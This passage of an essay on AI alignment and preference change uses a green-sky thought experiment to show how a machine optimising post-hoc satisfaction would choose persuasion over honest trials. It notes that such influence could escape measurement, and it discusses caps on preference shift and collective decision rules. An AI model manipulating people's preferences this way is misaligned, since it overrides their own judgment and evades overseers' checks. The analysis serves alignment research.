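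All eight approaches that Carroll and colleagues compared either allow influence that people would object to or are too cautious to be much use. They assumed that the machine knew all of the person's possible preferences and how those preferences would change, so better knowledge of people would not solve the problem.

Unknown preferences make this problem worse. Bob objected at first, so the machine had to overcome a cost of 100, but someone who has never thought about the sky has no objection to overcome. Suppose the machine in the earlier example could persuade everyone that the new colour was beautiful, before anyone had formed a view, at a cost of 2. If it counted only how people felt afterwards, it would value this at 5 − 2 = 3, which is more than the 2.5 from an honest trial, so it would choose persuasion.

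An honest trial isn't entirely safe either, because people may come to like the new colour through exposure alone. But its designers can let people end it, and can have someone other than the machine describe the options.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a machine may shift someone's preferences. Researchers would compare how her preferences develop under the machine with how they would have developed under some baseline, and cap both the total difference and the difference at each step. Where they couldn't observe her preferences directly, they could compare what she would do in the same situation with the machine and under the baseline.

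This could work for Bob, whose viewing habits would change visibly. The influence would be easier to miss with the sky, because what people do under a blue sky shows nothing about how they feel about other colours. A machine could persuade everyone to prefer green, and the researchers would measure no change until somebody offered a choice of skies. They would have to ask people about the sky before the machine had mentioned it, and ask again later. They would also need a comparison group that the machine never reached, which may not exist if everyone uses the same few systems. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies this question for whole populations, where the strength of the machine's alignment interacts with social networks and changes in the environment.

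### A fruit for one person and a sky for everyone

The durian case need not be very difficult. A machine can tell Russell what the fruit smells like, check that he isn't allergic to it, and offer him a small piece. If he hates it, he has lost a few minutes and can refuse the rest. If he would rather not find out whether he likes it, he can decline the taste, and his choice doesn't affect anyone else.

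In the sky example, everyone would react in the same way. Suppose instead that the 70 and 30 per cent are shares of the population. Seven people in ten would gain 5 from the plan, and the other three would lose 15.

If each person could take or leave the plan, like a fruit, the machine could let everyone find out which group they were in. The seven would accept and the three would refuse, for an average gain of 3.5 before subtracting any loss from the tasting itself. But everyone has to have the same sky. Even if a perfect trial showed who minded, the machine could only choose between an average of −1 with the change and 0 without it, so learning people's preferences would not improve the result.

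These averages assume that one person's loss can be set against another's gain, which many people would dispute. Other rules have problems too. A vote would approve the change by seven to three, even though the change would do more harm than good on these figures. Requiring everyone to agree would have kept the haze over the town, and it would block this change too, because at least one person in eight billion would always object.

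A trial of a green sky would also include everyone who had refused to take part, and anyone born while it lasted. So there is a good case for a machine to leave the sky alone unless people have decided otherwise through a process they accept, and not to try to influence their decision. People could decide this without knowing whether they would like a green sky. They could settle whether they were willing to live under one for a year to find out, how large a minority could call off the trial, and who would check that the sky was blue again afterwards.
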